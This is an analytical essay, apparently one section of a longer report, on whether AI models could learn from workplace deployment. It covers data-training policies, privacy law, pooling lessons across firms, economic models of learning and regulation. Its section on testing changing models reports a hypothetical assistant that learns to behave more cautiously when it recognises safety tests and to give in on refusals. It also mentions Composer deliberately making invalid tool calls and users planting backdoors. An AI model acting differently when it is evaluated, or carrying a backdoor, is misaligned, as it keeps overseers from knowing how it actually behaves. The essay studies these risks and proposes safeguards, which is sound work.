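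Composer is the closest known case to a frontier model whose weights are updated from use. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the newer Composer 2.5 as a rival to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in programming. But the results above come from the earlier Composer 1.5, and Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Composer's developers care only about software engineering inside Cursor.

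No general-purpose frontier model has been confirmed to update its weights from live work, which is consistent with Mint's October column. Companies could be using such a model internally without announcing it.

Some developers are trying to teach models individual jobs. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. The start-up Engram says in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that it trains a separate model for each team, often with LoRA or similar methods, but gives no results there. Hübotter (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation*, describes one tool as "Claude Code, but updating model weights." The tool had more than 3,000 stars on GitHub, so programmers are interested, but stars don't measure whether the updates help them.

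### Practice in simulations

Patel's idea of "dreaming" is a more speculative way to make up for the shortage of live experience. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he imagines a model that builds a simulation of the work it has seen, tries different strategies there, and trains on those that succeed. This would use far more computing power than writing a summary at the end of a session, but a few days at an office might provide material for thousands of practice attempts.

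Patel takes encouragement from EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari video games. He thinks it would probably beat a person if each had two hours to learn an unfamiliar game. It learns so much in that time because it simulates dozens of games for every step it takes in the real one.

A system can discover an Atari game's fixed rules by playing, but office work also involves people. Jackson and colleagues turned to live use partly because they found it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. A claims system could invent a thousand late claims to practice on, but it would also have to invent the reviewer's reactions. If it had already learned the holiday-home rule correctly, the practice might help it apply the rule to unusual cases, but if it had learned the rule incorrectly, the simulated reviewer would keep approving the same mistake.

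## Can lessons from one workplace be pooled with those from others?

Suppose the insurer's system can learn from each day's corrections overnight without losing old skills. Others will benefit only if the lessons go into a shared model that learns from thousands of offices, much as Cursor's Tab model learns from all its users, rather than staying in the insurer's own weights.

Patel thinks developers are wasting this opportunity. In his June 2026 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he wrote that AI laboratories use 30 to 50 percent of their computing power to run models for users. He complained that this does almost nothing to improve the models, although it is where they are used in real organizations and make real mistakes. In his sketch of late 2027, a model learns from all its users, but he also writes that knowledge of how one organization works can't go into a shared training run. Both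 can be true, because a single correction may contain lessons that help everyone and lessons that help only one office.

### General and local lessons

In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from specific training, which helps mainly at the firm that provides it. Learning to read a contract is general, while learning who approves large payments is specific. Some skills fall in between. In a 1995 study of American workers who had lost their jobs, Derek Neal found evidence that employers pay for skills that are useful throughout an industry but not outside it.

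The holiday-home correction contains all three kinds of knowledge. A system that learned to check how a deadline is counted before enforcing it would do better at almost any office work. Any property insurer could use the fact that owners of holiday homes often discover damage months late. The practice of counting the deadline from the date of discovery is specific to this office.

A developer that pools corrections has to keep these lessons separate. If nine insurers count the thirty days from the damage and one counts from discovery, a model that can't identify which insurer it is working for will probably learn the majority's rule and keep refusing the holiday-home owner. A model that can identify the insurer could learn all ten firms' practices, but each firm's rules would then be in weights that its competitors also use.

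Moving the lessons costs money too. In 1994 Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, called information "sticky" when it is expensive to transfer to another place in a form that people there can use. The holiday-home rule fits in one sentence, so it isn't sticky. The reviewer's sense that a late claim looks dishonest is very sticky, and a developer might need thousands of complete claim files to teach it. Since that judgment would help every insurer and the rule helps only one, the lessons most worth pooling may also be among the most expensive to transfer.

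Von Hippel also argued that when information is costly to move, people tend to solve the problem where the information already is. For AI, that would mean training models at the customer's office instead of sending the files to the developer.

### What developers may train on

The three largest American developers treat personal and business accounts differently. The table shows their main rules in late 2026.

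| Company | Personal accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | Does not train unless the customer opts in |
| Anthropic | Asks users to choose, and may train unless they opt out | Does not train unless the customer opts in |
| Google | Trains on chats while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Does not train models for use outside the customer's organization |

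According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the setting that allows training is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. If a user turns it off but later rates a reply, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. It may also train on sessions in Daybreak, its program for sensitive security work, whatever the user's setting.

In 2025, Anthropic began asking private users whether it could train on their chats. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it keeps new chats for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days otherwise. The terms quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such policies, allow training on feedback and on chats flagged for safety review even after a user opts out. But Anthropic does not train on the raw contents of connected services such as Google Drive, so an insurer's manual stored there would be excluded unless someone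 copied its text into a chat.

Google lets private users of its Gemini apps control whether it trains on their chats through their activity settings. These settings don't cover the anonymized data that Google produces from chats to improve its services. ConductAtlas' *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists a default storage period of 18 months. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. The table's entry for Google's business customers comes from an independent summary, BAA Atlas' *Does Google Gemini train on your data?*, not Google's contract.

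Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the company to treat business customers' inputs and outputs as confidential. Customers can opt in to training by switching on "Development Partner Mode," according to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*. OpenAI also lets organizations that use its models through their own software share inputs, outputs and test data for training. An insurer could therefore share its corrections for training by changing a setting.

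Permission to store data is separate from permission to train on it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes business data from its programming interface within 30 days. For certain models, it may keep the data for safety reviews even if the customer had arranged for it to store nothing, but that clause does not permit training. OpenAI saves business chats until someone deletes them, and according to OpenAI Academy, owners of Enterprise accounts can set a limit of 90 days or more.

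None of the three companies appears to have published how much of its usage falls under terms that allow training. Much of the local knowledge that Patel wants models to learn is probably in business accounts, which developers exclude from training by default. Some of that knowledge still reaches developers through the personal AI tools that many employees use for work. If the insurer's reviewer pastes a claim into a personal ChatGPT account with the default setting and corrects the response, OpenAI may train on a correction that the insurer's contract would have kept out of training.

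### Health records and personal data

Even if the insurer wanted to share everything, it might not be legally allowed to. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, for each use of personal data. A claimant who sends photographs of a flooded kitchen to get paid has not agreed to let an AI company train on them, so the insurer would have to justify the new purpose. The regulation is stricter about health data, which organizations may use only under listed exceptions such as explicit consent.

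People can also ask a company to erase their data, but the data is difficult to remove once a model has learned from it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data does not automatically count as anonymous. The rules on personal data may therefore apply to the model's weights.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but its health privacy law, HIPAA, binds hospitals, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient records for them. A contractor may use the records only as the law and its contract allow, which usually rules out training a product for other customers. These limits stop applying once someone properly removes the patients' identities. One approved method is to delete 18 kinds of identifier, including names and exact dates. But if a health insurer deletes every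 date from its late claims, a model can't learn from them how the insurer counts a thirty-day deadline.

Financial privacy law and state laws would cover our water-damage insurer, but HIPAA would not. The holiday-home rule contains no personal data, so privacy law would not stop the insurer from sharing it. The claim files that might teach a model to recognize dishonesty are full of personal data, so privacy law mostly restricts the sharing of lessons that can't be written down as rules.

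Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in a piece published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that such limits will slow parallel learning. Their argument is strongest for this second kind of lesson and for fields such as medicine.

### A system trained on the best workers' conversations

The customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues provides good evidence that pooling works inside one company. It measured the effects of the tool that helped new workers improve so quickly. The 5,172 workers, most of them in the Philippines, had three million chats with small American businesses. They all supported the same software company's products, some as its employees and others through outsourcing firms.

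The tool was a version of OpenAI's GPT. It learned from past conversations that its maker had labeled with how they ended, how long they took and whether the company considered the worker a top performer. The tool suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Workers could ignore its suggestions, and followed about 38 percent of them.

The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. It had bought a limited number of licenses, and only two people ran the required training sessions, so workers on the same team got access at different times. This let Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compare how workers' output changed after they got the tool with how the output of colleagues without it changed over the same months.

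The tool raised the average number of problems workers solved per hour by 15 percent, from 1.97 to 2.27. The least skilled fifth of workers gained 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing and solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems than before. The less skilled workers also began to write more like the best ones. When the tool broke down, workers who had used it still did better than before they got it, so they had learned something from it.

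Some of the tool's advice was general. Customers at almost any company like cheerful promises of quick help, for example. Other advice was specific to the product. If a customer couldn't track employees' hours on business trips, the right answer depended on whether they had bought the standard or the premium version. The researchers did not divide the 15 percent between these two kinds of advice.

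The tool helped most with fairly rare problems, where pooling should matter most. If each of 5,000 workers has a certain problem once a year, it comes up about 14 times a day across the company. An exception that comes up four times a year at one insurer would come up 2,000 times a year across 500 insurers with the same practice. A training method that needs hundreds of examples would work only with the group's pooled cases.

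Managers chose when each worker got access, which might have distorted the results, but workers in a small randomized pilot made similar gains. A more important limitation for the question of deployment is that all the workers served one company, which owned the conversations and benefited from every improvement. The study therefore doesn't show whether one software company's chats would help another's support staff, or whether either company would agree to share them.

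### Ways to learn without sharing files

The simplest alternative is to give each customer its own weights. OpenAI promises business customers that nobody else will use their custom models, and Anthropic's terms treat the material customers supply for such training as their own. This keeps the insurer's lessons from its rivals, but the insurer can't learn from theirs either, so it has only its own four holiday-home claims a year to train on. It also has to pay for the training and tests, and probably repeat them whenever the developer retires the underlying model.

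Training inside the insurer's own systems protects the files further, because they never leave those systems. The insurer then needs machines, specialists and a copy of the model's weights. Developers of closed models rarely share their weights, so the insurer would probably have to use an open-weight model, which Patel thinks would be about four months behind the best closed ones.

Federated learning, which Google developed in the 2010s and used for phone keyboards, combines local training with pooling. The developer sends every insurer the same model. Each insurer trains it on its own claims and returns only the changes to the weights. The developer averages these changes and sends out an improved model, without ever receiving a claim file. But every insurer has to run the training, and researchers have shown that outsiders can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the weight changes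 alone.

Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits this leakage. The developer caps how much any one participant can influence the model and adds random noise to the training. If the guarantee protects whole firms, then for any behavior the trained model might show:

P(behavior, with the insurer's data) ≤ e^ε × P(behavior, without it)

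Here P is the probability that training produces the behavior, and a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. Methods for training neural networks usually provide a slightly weaker guarantee that allows a small chance of failure.

Suppose ε is 1, and a model trained without the insurer's data has a 1 percent chance of learning to count from discovery for holiday homes. With the insurer's data, the chance can be at most:

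e¹ × 1 percent ≈ 2.7 percent

The guarantee keeps the insurer's practice secret by making it nearly impossible for the model to learn it. If the developer protects individual claims instead of whole firms, the limit loosens. With four holiday-home claims, it becomes:

e⁴ × 1 percent ≈ 55 percent

This is only an upper limit, but it shows that protecting claimants doesn't necessarily protect the insurer. The model can still learn a practice that 200 insurers share, even if it learns almost nothing from any one of them. Strong privacy protection therefore lets a developer pool the knowledge of an industry while discarding what is specific to each firm. That may be the right result for a shared model, though the insurer would still have to teach its own system the holiday-home rule.

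The noise also makes models worse. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google's researchers said that private training produced models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. An insurer that adds private training to an already capable model should lose less, since it starts with the model's existing skills.

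### Why a firm might keep its lessons to itself

At Davos in January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that a firm has no sovereignty unless it can put its tacit knowledge into the weights of a model it controls (transcript in Digital Watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026). Otherwise, he said, it is "leaking enterprise value to some model company somewhere." He thought this control mattered much more than the location of the data center.

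He returned to the subject in an essay later that year, recommending that firms train models on their own data and keep private tests of whether the models are improving at the firm's work, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems*. Microsoft sells the computing services firms would need for this, so his advice also serves the company's interests.

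Nadella's warning seems exaggerated for firms on ordinary business contracts, because the developers promise not to train on their data by default. A firm can also control its knowledge without owning any weights, because notes belong to whoever keeps them. In the simulated bank, notes remained useful after a change of model. Private weights are harder to move, which matters for Nadella's own advice because The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency hollowed out firms* reports that he considers the ability to switch general models a test of sovereignty.

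At Davos, he suggested that firms build their own models by distilling existing ones, which means training a new model on the outputs of others. This could also cause legal trouble, because Anthropic doesn't allow its business customers to use its services to train competing AI models. Lawyers would have to determine whether a claims model used only inside the insurer competes with Claude.

Becker's distinction gives firms a more general reason to hold back. He argued that firms in a competitive market won't pay for general training, because workers can take the skill to another employer. Workers pay for it instead, by accepting lower wages while they learn. A shared AI model works for every employer at once, so an insurer that pays its reviewers to correct the model also improves it for its rivals. By Becker's logic, the developer should bear the cost, perhaps by charging less to customers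 who share their corrections.

Firms with the most skilled workers would have the least to gain from pooling lessons. In the customer-support study, the best workers supplied the examples that the tool learned from but did not become more productive themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that these workers increasingly followed the tool's suggestions, which could leave later versions with fewer original answers to learn from. They ask whether companies should pay workers for such data. An insurer with unusually good fraud reviewers would be in a worse position than those workers, because by sharing its lessons it would be helping competitors rather than colleagues.

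Still, competitors share information when each gains more than it gives up. American insurers have long reported claims to a common database, now run by the data company Verisk, partly because they can't spot someone claiming twice for the same damage unless both insurers report it. They might pool lessons about fraud for the same reason, while keeping private how they price policies or treat loyal customers.

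The most general lesson from the holiday-home case is to check how a deadline is counted before enforcing it. Sharing this lesson would reveal no secrets, but the insurer has little reason to make the effort.

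## Would wider deployment then speed up capability growth?

If enough firms share their corrections, and a developer can train one model on all of them without damaging it, the deployment feedback loop could begin. How much it would speed up progress depends on how much the model can still learn from the ten-thousandth workplace, and on how long those lessons take to arrive.

### The broadly deployed intelligence explosion

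In his June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel proposed a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion," which differs from the usual idea of runaway recursive self-improvement. Copies of one model would take different jobs across the economy and learn them as people do, and the developer would combine what the copies learned. One model would then be learning every job in the world. Patel thought it might in effect become a superintelligence quite rapidly, even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

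People can't combine experience like this. Thirty reviewers with ten years' experience each don't add up to one reviewer with three hundred, and when the best of them retires, a successor has to learn most of it again.

Patel described a possible mechanism in his December 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, and credited the idea to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Agents would do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which the developer would train on those lessons in batches. Each agent could specialize, combining general reasoning ability with the knowledge its job requires. Patel expected such learning to be the main source of further improvement once AGI existed.

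In Patel's late-2027 scenario on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, each approved week of work that the base model learns from would also extend its skills to related work. For example, a model that has practiced with accounting software might be good enough to spend a week on a real firm's books. It could learn there what clients dispute and take on some of those disputes in the next round. Patel thinks that by then models would improve mainly through deployment rather than through training before release.

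A user's approval soon after the work is done is weak evidence that the work is correct. The user may be happy with a tax return that contains an error the tax office will find eighteen months later. If the developer trains the model on that session right away, the model may repeat the error for other users.

### What economists know about learning from use

Kenneth Arrow made experience part of the theory of economic growth in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). One of his examples was aircraft production. The labor needed to build an airframe fell as the factory built more of the same type, roughly according to this rule:

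labor for the *N*th airframe ∝ *N*^(−1/3)

The eighth airframe therefore took half as much labor as the first, and the sixty-fourth took a quarter, so each halving required building eight times as many airframes. Arrow concluded that repeating the same problem brings sharply diminishing returns, and that steady improvement requires new problems. By his reasoning, a model would learn more from its first job in a hospital than from dealing with its thousandth burst pipe.

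Arrow's factories learned to make the same product more cheaply. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, study products that become more valuable to customers as the company collects data on their use. They model two competing firms, and in the simplest version a customer values a firm's product at:

value = *s* + *f*(min(*N*, *N*ₘₐₓ))

Here *s* is the value of the product before any learning, and *N* is the number of periods in which the firm has already served customers. The function *f* converts that experience into extra value. Beyond *N*ₘₐₓ, more data no longer improves the product.

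They distinguish two kinds of learning. In across-user learning, data from one customer improves the product for everyone, as when data from drivers' phones improves the traffic predictions in Google Maps. In within-user learning, the product improves only for the customer who supplied the data, as when a thermostat learns one household's habits. Patel's explosion requires across-user learning, but the holiday-home rule is an example of within-user learning.

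The value of extra data differs greatly between products. Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?* gives the example of a smart thermostat, which learns nearly everything it needs from a modest amount of use. This helps explain why Google's Nest faces strong competition. Driver-assistance systems may reach 90 percent accuracy fairly quickly and need far more driving to reach 99.99 percent, but the last few points are worth the most because they prevent deaths. Extra data can therefore have great economic value even when accuracy is improving slowly.

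Measurements of diminishing returns come mostly from older kinds of AI. Patrick Bajari and colleagues found in 2019 that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew, but by less and less. Adding more products to the data mostly did not help. Research on search engines is mixed. Hagiu and Wright cite a 2018 study by Schaefer and colleagues in which results improved with more data on earlier searches. But Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found little evidence in 2017 that keeping search records for a shorter time made results less accurate.

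The Amazon result is the closest match to the workplace question, and it suggests that much of what a system learns from one source of data doesn't transfer to others. A language model might transfer more, because it can read explanations and reason from one case to another, which Amazon's forecasting systems could not do. Still, Cursor's Composer gained only 2 or 3 percent from billions of tokens of live use.

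### An illustration of time to competence

A simple model helps to show when wider deployment would make a difference. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast:

time to competence = (outcomes needed ÷ usable outcomes per year) + delay before an outcome is known

Suppose an insurer wants its system to learn which refusals will be upheld if challenged. The office handles about 25,000 claims a year, but only 2,000 of them end in an audit, a complaint or a court ruling that shows whether the decision was right. Each result takes 18 months to arrive, and the system needs 10,000 of them.

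10,000 ÷ 2,000 + 1.5 = 6.5 years

The table shows what happens if one or two of the numbers change.

| Change | Calculation | Years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 ÷ 2,000 + 1.5 | 6.5 |
| The system needs a tenth as many outcomes | 1,000 ÷ 2,000 + 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ten similar insurers pool their outcomes | 10,000 ÷ 20,000 + 1.5 | 2.0 |
| A hundred insurers pool their outcomes | 10,000 ÷ 200,000 + 1.5 | 1.55 |
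| Ten insurers pool, and the system needs a tenth as many | 1,000 ÷ 20,000 + 1.5 | 1.55 |
| Results arrive after one month | 10,000 ÷ 2,000 + 0.08 | 5.1 |

Wider deployment raises only the number of usable outcomes per year. Going from one insurer to ten saves four and a half years. Going from ten to a hundred saves about five months, and going from a hundred to a thousand saves about 16 days. After that, the system spends almost all its time waiting for results, and adding insurers doesn't shorten the wait.

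With one insurer, collecting data takes longer than waiting to find out whether a decision was right if the system needs more than 2,000 × 1.5 = 3,000 outcomes. The insurer then gains most from better data efficiency or better access to data. If the system needs fewer outcomes, finding out sooner whether a decision was right helps most.

These results support Scott Alexander's argument, in AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that data efficiency can change and so does not set a fixed speed limit. Making its model ten times as efficient would save a laboratory as much time as persuading nine more insurers to share their data. If Narayanan and Kapoor's six-year wait comes mostly from inefficient learning, better research could remove most of it.

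But the delay is still there, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and it may count more than once. The formula assumes that the system can collect all its outcomes in one batch. Often a learner has to change its behavior, see what happens and change it again. If the efficient system needed four such rounds, it would have to wait four times:

1,000 ÷ 2,000 + 4 × 1.5 = 6.5 years

The repeated waiting would cancel the whole benefit of the tenfold improvement. Self-driving cars developed in rounds like this.

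The insurer could avoid much of the delay by training on an earlier signal. If an experienced reviewer's opinion on the same day were good enough, all 25,000 claims would be usable, and the system could collect 10,000 outcomes in about five months. The system would also learn the reviewers' mistakes, because no court would have corrected them yet. A good early signal may not exist for Patel's examples of hard jobs, such as building a business. He writes that the real result can take months or years to appear.

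### If deployment teaches little, or a great deal

If most workplace lessons apply only where they were learned, deployment will do little to improve a shared model, and slow adoption by firms won't hold back AI capabilities. The results from the simulated bank are consistent with this, since notes on some tasks did not help the agents with new ones.

AI would learn much more from wider deployment if capability depended on rare cases that come up in many places. If an important exception occurs once in a million jobs and each agent does a hundred jobs a year, a thousand agents would meet it about once a decade, while a million agents would meet it a hundred times a year. Patel doubts that this matters for consultants. He asks whether the millionth agent would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. Rare cases might matter more for drivers or surgeons, because one unfamiliar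 situation can kill someone. In such fields, slow adoption would also slow the AI's improvement.

Finally, developers might get the experience without customers, through accurate simulations or internal use. Both terms in the formula then fall almost to zero, as they did for AlphaZero and can for programming, where tests show within minutes whether code works.

A reader of Patel's December essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site described a mixture of internal work and deployment, in which thousands of agents could work together as a company inside the AI company. They would talk to customers, notice which skills were missing, build practice tasks and retrain the model. The group might need a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a skill, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting it, it could still learn faster. The reader said this wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody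 can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

Each of these cases probably holds for some kinds of work. An AI developer can have its models practice programming internally, but it has to wait for results from courts and clinical trials, and it gains little from learning one insurer's internal rules. So even a very successful method of learning from deployment would probably speed up progress unevenly.

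### Whether one company would run away with the lead

In *Satya Nadella*, his November 2025 interview with Microsoft's chief executive, Patel raised the possibility of a runaway lead. He asked whether the leading model could still be swapped for another if its copies learned every job and pooled their lessons. Nadella answered that if a single model were the most widely deployed, saw all the data and learned continuously, "that's game set match and you shut shop."

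Nadella didn't expect this to happen. He compared models to databases, where no single product suits every use. He thought continual learning would give some models a network effect, which he called "data liquidity," but that no model would have it in every field, country and type of customer at once. Microsoft sells models from different companies, so it would benefit from a market that no single model dominates.

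In his December essay, Patel expected continual learning to improve gradually, as in-context learning has since GPT-3. One laboratory would release an early version, rivals would learn how it worked by using it, and they would soon have something slightly better. He accepted that a complete solution that appeared suddenly would settle the competition between laboratories. He also expected diminishing returns, because the first thousand consultant agents would learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand would learn less. Earlier advantages that people had expected to reinforce themselves, such as data from chat users, had done little to reduce competition.

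By August 2026 Patel's emphasis had changed, and he predicted that the returns to being ahead would accelerate and that continual learning would give the leading laboratories a lasting advantage. For a firm, switching models would be like firing an employee with months of experience and training a new one from scratch. Developers might subsidize customers who let the model train on their sessions, or withhold their best models from customers who refuse.

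These predictions are partly compatible, because a rival can copy a learning method without obtaining the experience another company has collected. But diminishing returns would limit the value of that experience. If the leader learns little from its second thousand consultants, a rival that has placed a thousand of its own is not far behind.

In Hagiu and Wright's terms, learning across customers gives a company an advantage with new customers, while learning about one customer only makes that customer reluctant to leave. In their model, a company with only across-customer learning that wins one period wins every later one. A rival with less data can still win at the start if it has more to gain from future data and therefore offers lower prices. A company's position is easiest to defend when it has both kinds of learning. Even so, Hagiu and Wright conclude in *Data-enabled learning*, a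 follow-up on policy, that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones, such as those of a telephone network.

Radsch (2026) is more worried, arguing in *Layered Data Layered Power* that market power comes increasingly from shaping which data will exist and who can get it, rather than from owning large collections. Her case study is Google's illegal monopoly in search. By this reasoning, a developer whose agents worked in most offices could decide which corrections to record and who could see them. A competitor might imitate the current model's answers and still lack later corrections.

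Switching may also become easier as models learn faster. Few firms would change models for a small improvement if the replacement needed six months to learn an office's practices, but many would if it needed a week. Faster learning would therefore make a model's experience valuable, but also easier for a competitor to acquire.

### Whether the gains would feed on themselves

A company could dominate the market without its model improving explosively. Explosive improvement would require each improvement to bring in enough new experience to produce the next one at least as fast.

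Arrow's cube-root rule shows how demanding this is. Suppose an AI system's error rate fell with the cube root of its total experience, as the labor needed per airplane did in aircraft factories. If people used the system at a constant rate, its error rate at the end of year one would halve by the end of year eight and halve again by the end of year 64. If use instead doubled each time the error rate halved, rising in proportion throughout, the first halving would come by the end of year four and the second by the end of year 16.

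The feedback loop would save decades, but each halving of mistakes would still take longer than the one before. For mistakes to keep halving at regular intervals, use would have to grow eightfold with every halving. The exponent for AI at work may be quite different from the one for airframes, and customers might use a system much more once it became reliable enough to work alone. But a feedback loop between use and quality is not enough to produce explosive growth in capability.

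Computing power could also slow the process. Greenblatt, in his comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, pointed out that a model which learned on the job might not become superintelligent so rapidly if efficient learning takes a great deal of computation. Suppose a developer uses 40 percent of its computing power to serve customers, which is within Patel's estimate, and learning from a session takes ten times as much computation as the session itself. Even if the developer spent the other 60 percent on nothing else, it could learn from only 15 percent of its sessions:

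60 ÷ (40 × 10) = 15 percent

Separate weights for each customer add another cost. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it is writing more than 2,400 pieces of text at once, because each read of the weights from memory can then be used for all of them. A large company with its own updated weights could produce that much traffic, but one person might pay over a hundred times as much per word. An office that handles a hundred claims a day would also fall far short. The problem largely disappears if what the model learns from each customer fits into small LoRA tables, since many customers can then share the main weights.

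### Testing a model that keeps changing

Because a released model's weights are fixed, the results of its safety tests stay valid until the next version. Oxford AIGI argues that they stop being valid if the weights change during use, because customers soon have a model that nobody tested.

Its example is an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then learns from users for six months. CodeBot gets better at exploiting software flaws by discussing them with security researchers, who have good reasons to ask. Other users object when it refuses requests, and most of them turn out to have legitimate purposes, so it gradually learns to give in. It might also learn to recognize the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one. All of this can happen without anyone attacking the system. CodeBot could also forget some of its safety training,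 since that training is stored in the same weights as everything else.

These are thought experiments, and Oxford AIGI believes that large-scale continual learning is still far off for the most advanced models. But real updates have gone wrong, as when Composer deliberately made invalid tool calls and Kongsilp's small models got worse.

Pooling adds a risk of sabotage. Patel asks how a developer would stop users from planting a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. The damage could reach every customer in a shared model, whereas a malicious customer with separate weights could harm only its own copy.

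Oxford AIGI lists several possible remedies and considers none of them fully developed. One is to limit how far a model may move from the version that evaluators tested, and to retest it if it goes further. Each updated model has to be compared with that tested version, because small changes can add up. If a developer compared each daily update only with the previous day's model, and let the rate of helping with dangerous requests rise by up to half a percentage point each time, 90 updates could all pass and still raise the rate by 45 points. It is also hard to choose a measure of distance, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behavior.

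Regulators could require developers to log what a model learns. If the claims system began paying every late claim under $500, investigators might use the log to trace that rule to the tired reviewer who taught it. But a detailed log would contain corrections that customers want to keep confidential. Developers could also keep the parts of a model that implement safe behavior separate from the parts that learn. LoRA stores new lessons separately from the original weights, but both still affect the model's answers.

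Continuous certification would replace a single approval with constant monitoring. Oxford AIGI warns that the model might learn from the tests and become good at passing them. A developer could avoid most of this problem by testing a copy of the model and discarding it afterwards, as long as the tests never entered the training data some other way.

Oxford AIGI compares ordinary testing to a driving test for a car that rebuilds its own engine afterwards. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, might provide faster checks. If researchers knew which internal features make a model refuse dangerous requests, they could check after each update that those features were still there. This might reveal damage before the model's behavior changed. But current methods mostly describe fixed models, and tools for tracking features through training are not yet mature.

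Developers already have a simpler option. They can keep testing and releasing separate versions, but more often, as Cursor does with Composer about every five hours. Automatic tests can keep up with that pace, but expert searches for dangerous abilities take weeks. Patel suggests that governments inspect developers every month or quarter instead of before each release. At Cursor's pace, a developer could release more than 400 versions between quarterly inspections.

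Competition would also push companies to shorten testing before release. Patel points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not offer it to the public until June. If models learned mainly from deployment, the company would miss out during those four months on experience that a competitor could be collecting with a weaker model.

### How current rules treat later changes

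The EU's AI Act only partly assumes a clear line between development and deployment, although Oxford AIGI cites it among current frameworks that make this assumption. European Commission guidelines from 2025 treat a general-purpose model as the same model throughout its life, even if its developer keeps training it after release. The developer must keep the model's documentation current and, if the model poses systemic risks, continue to assess them. Under the accompanying voluntary code of practice, developers should update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

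The guidelines have a different rule for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. Such a company generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. An insurer that trained a few LoRA tables each night would use far less, but its version could still behave very differently from the one the original developer tested.

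California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. This works well for a model with a new name and a release date, but it is less clear when a series of minor daily updates becomes a substantial modification.

The AI Act mentions continued learning directly in its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A substantial modification to such a system will require a new assessment of whether it meets the law's requirements. But changes don't count as substantial if the provider planned them and described them in the original assessment. The Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so a system that settles water damage claims would probably fall outside it.

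The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan that states which changes it will make to a device's AI, how it will test them and what effects it expects. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. This suits a scanner that learns to work with images from a new machine. Such a plan would be much harder to write for an AI employee, because the main reason to let it learn on the job is that nobody can list beforehand what it will need to know.
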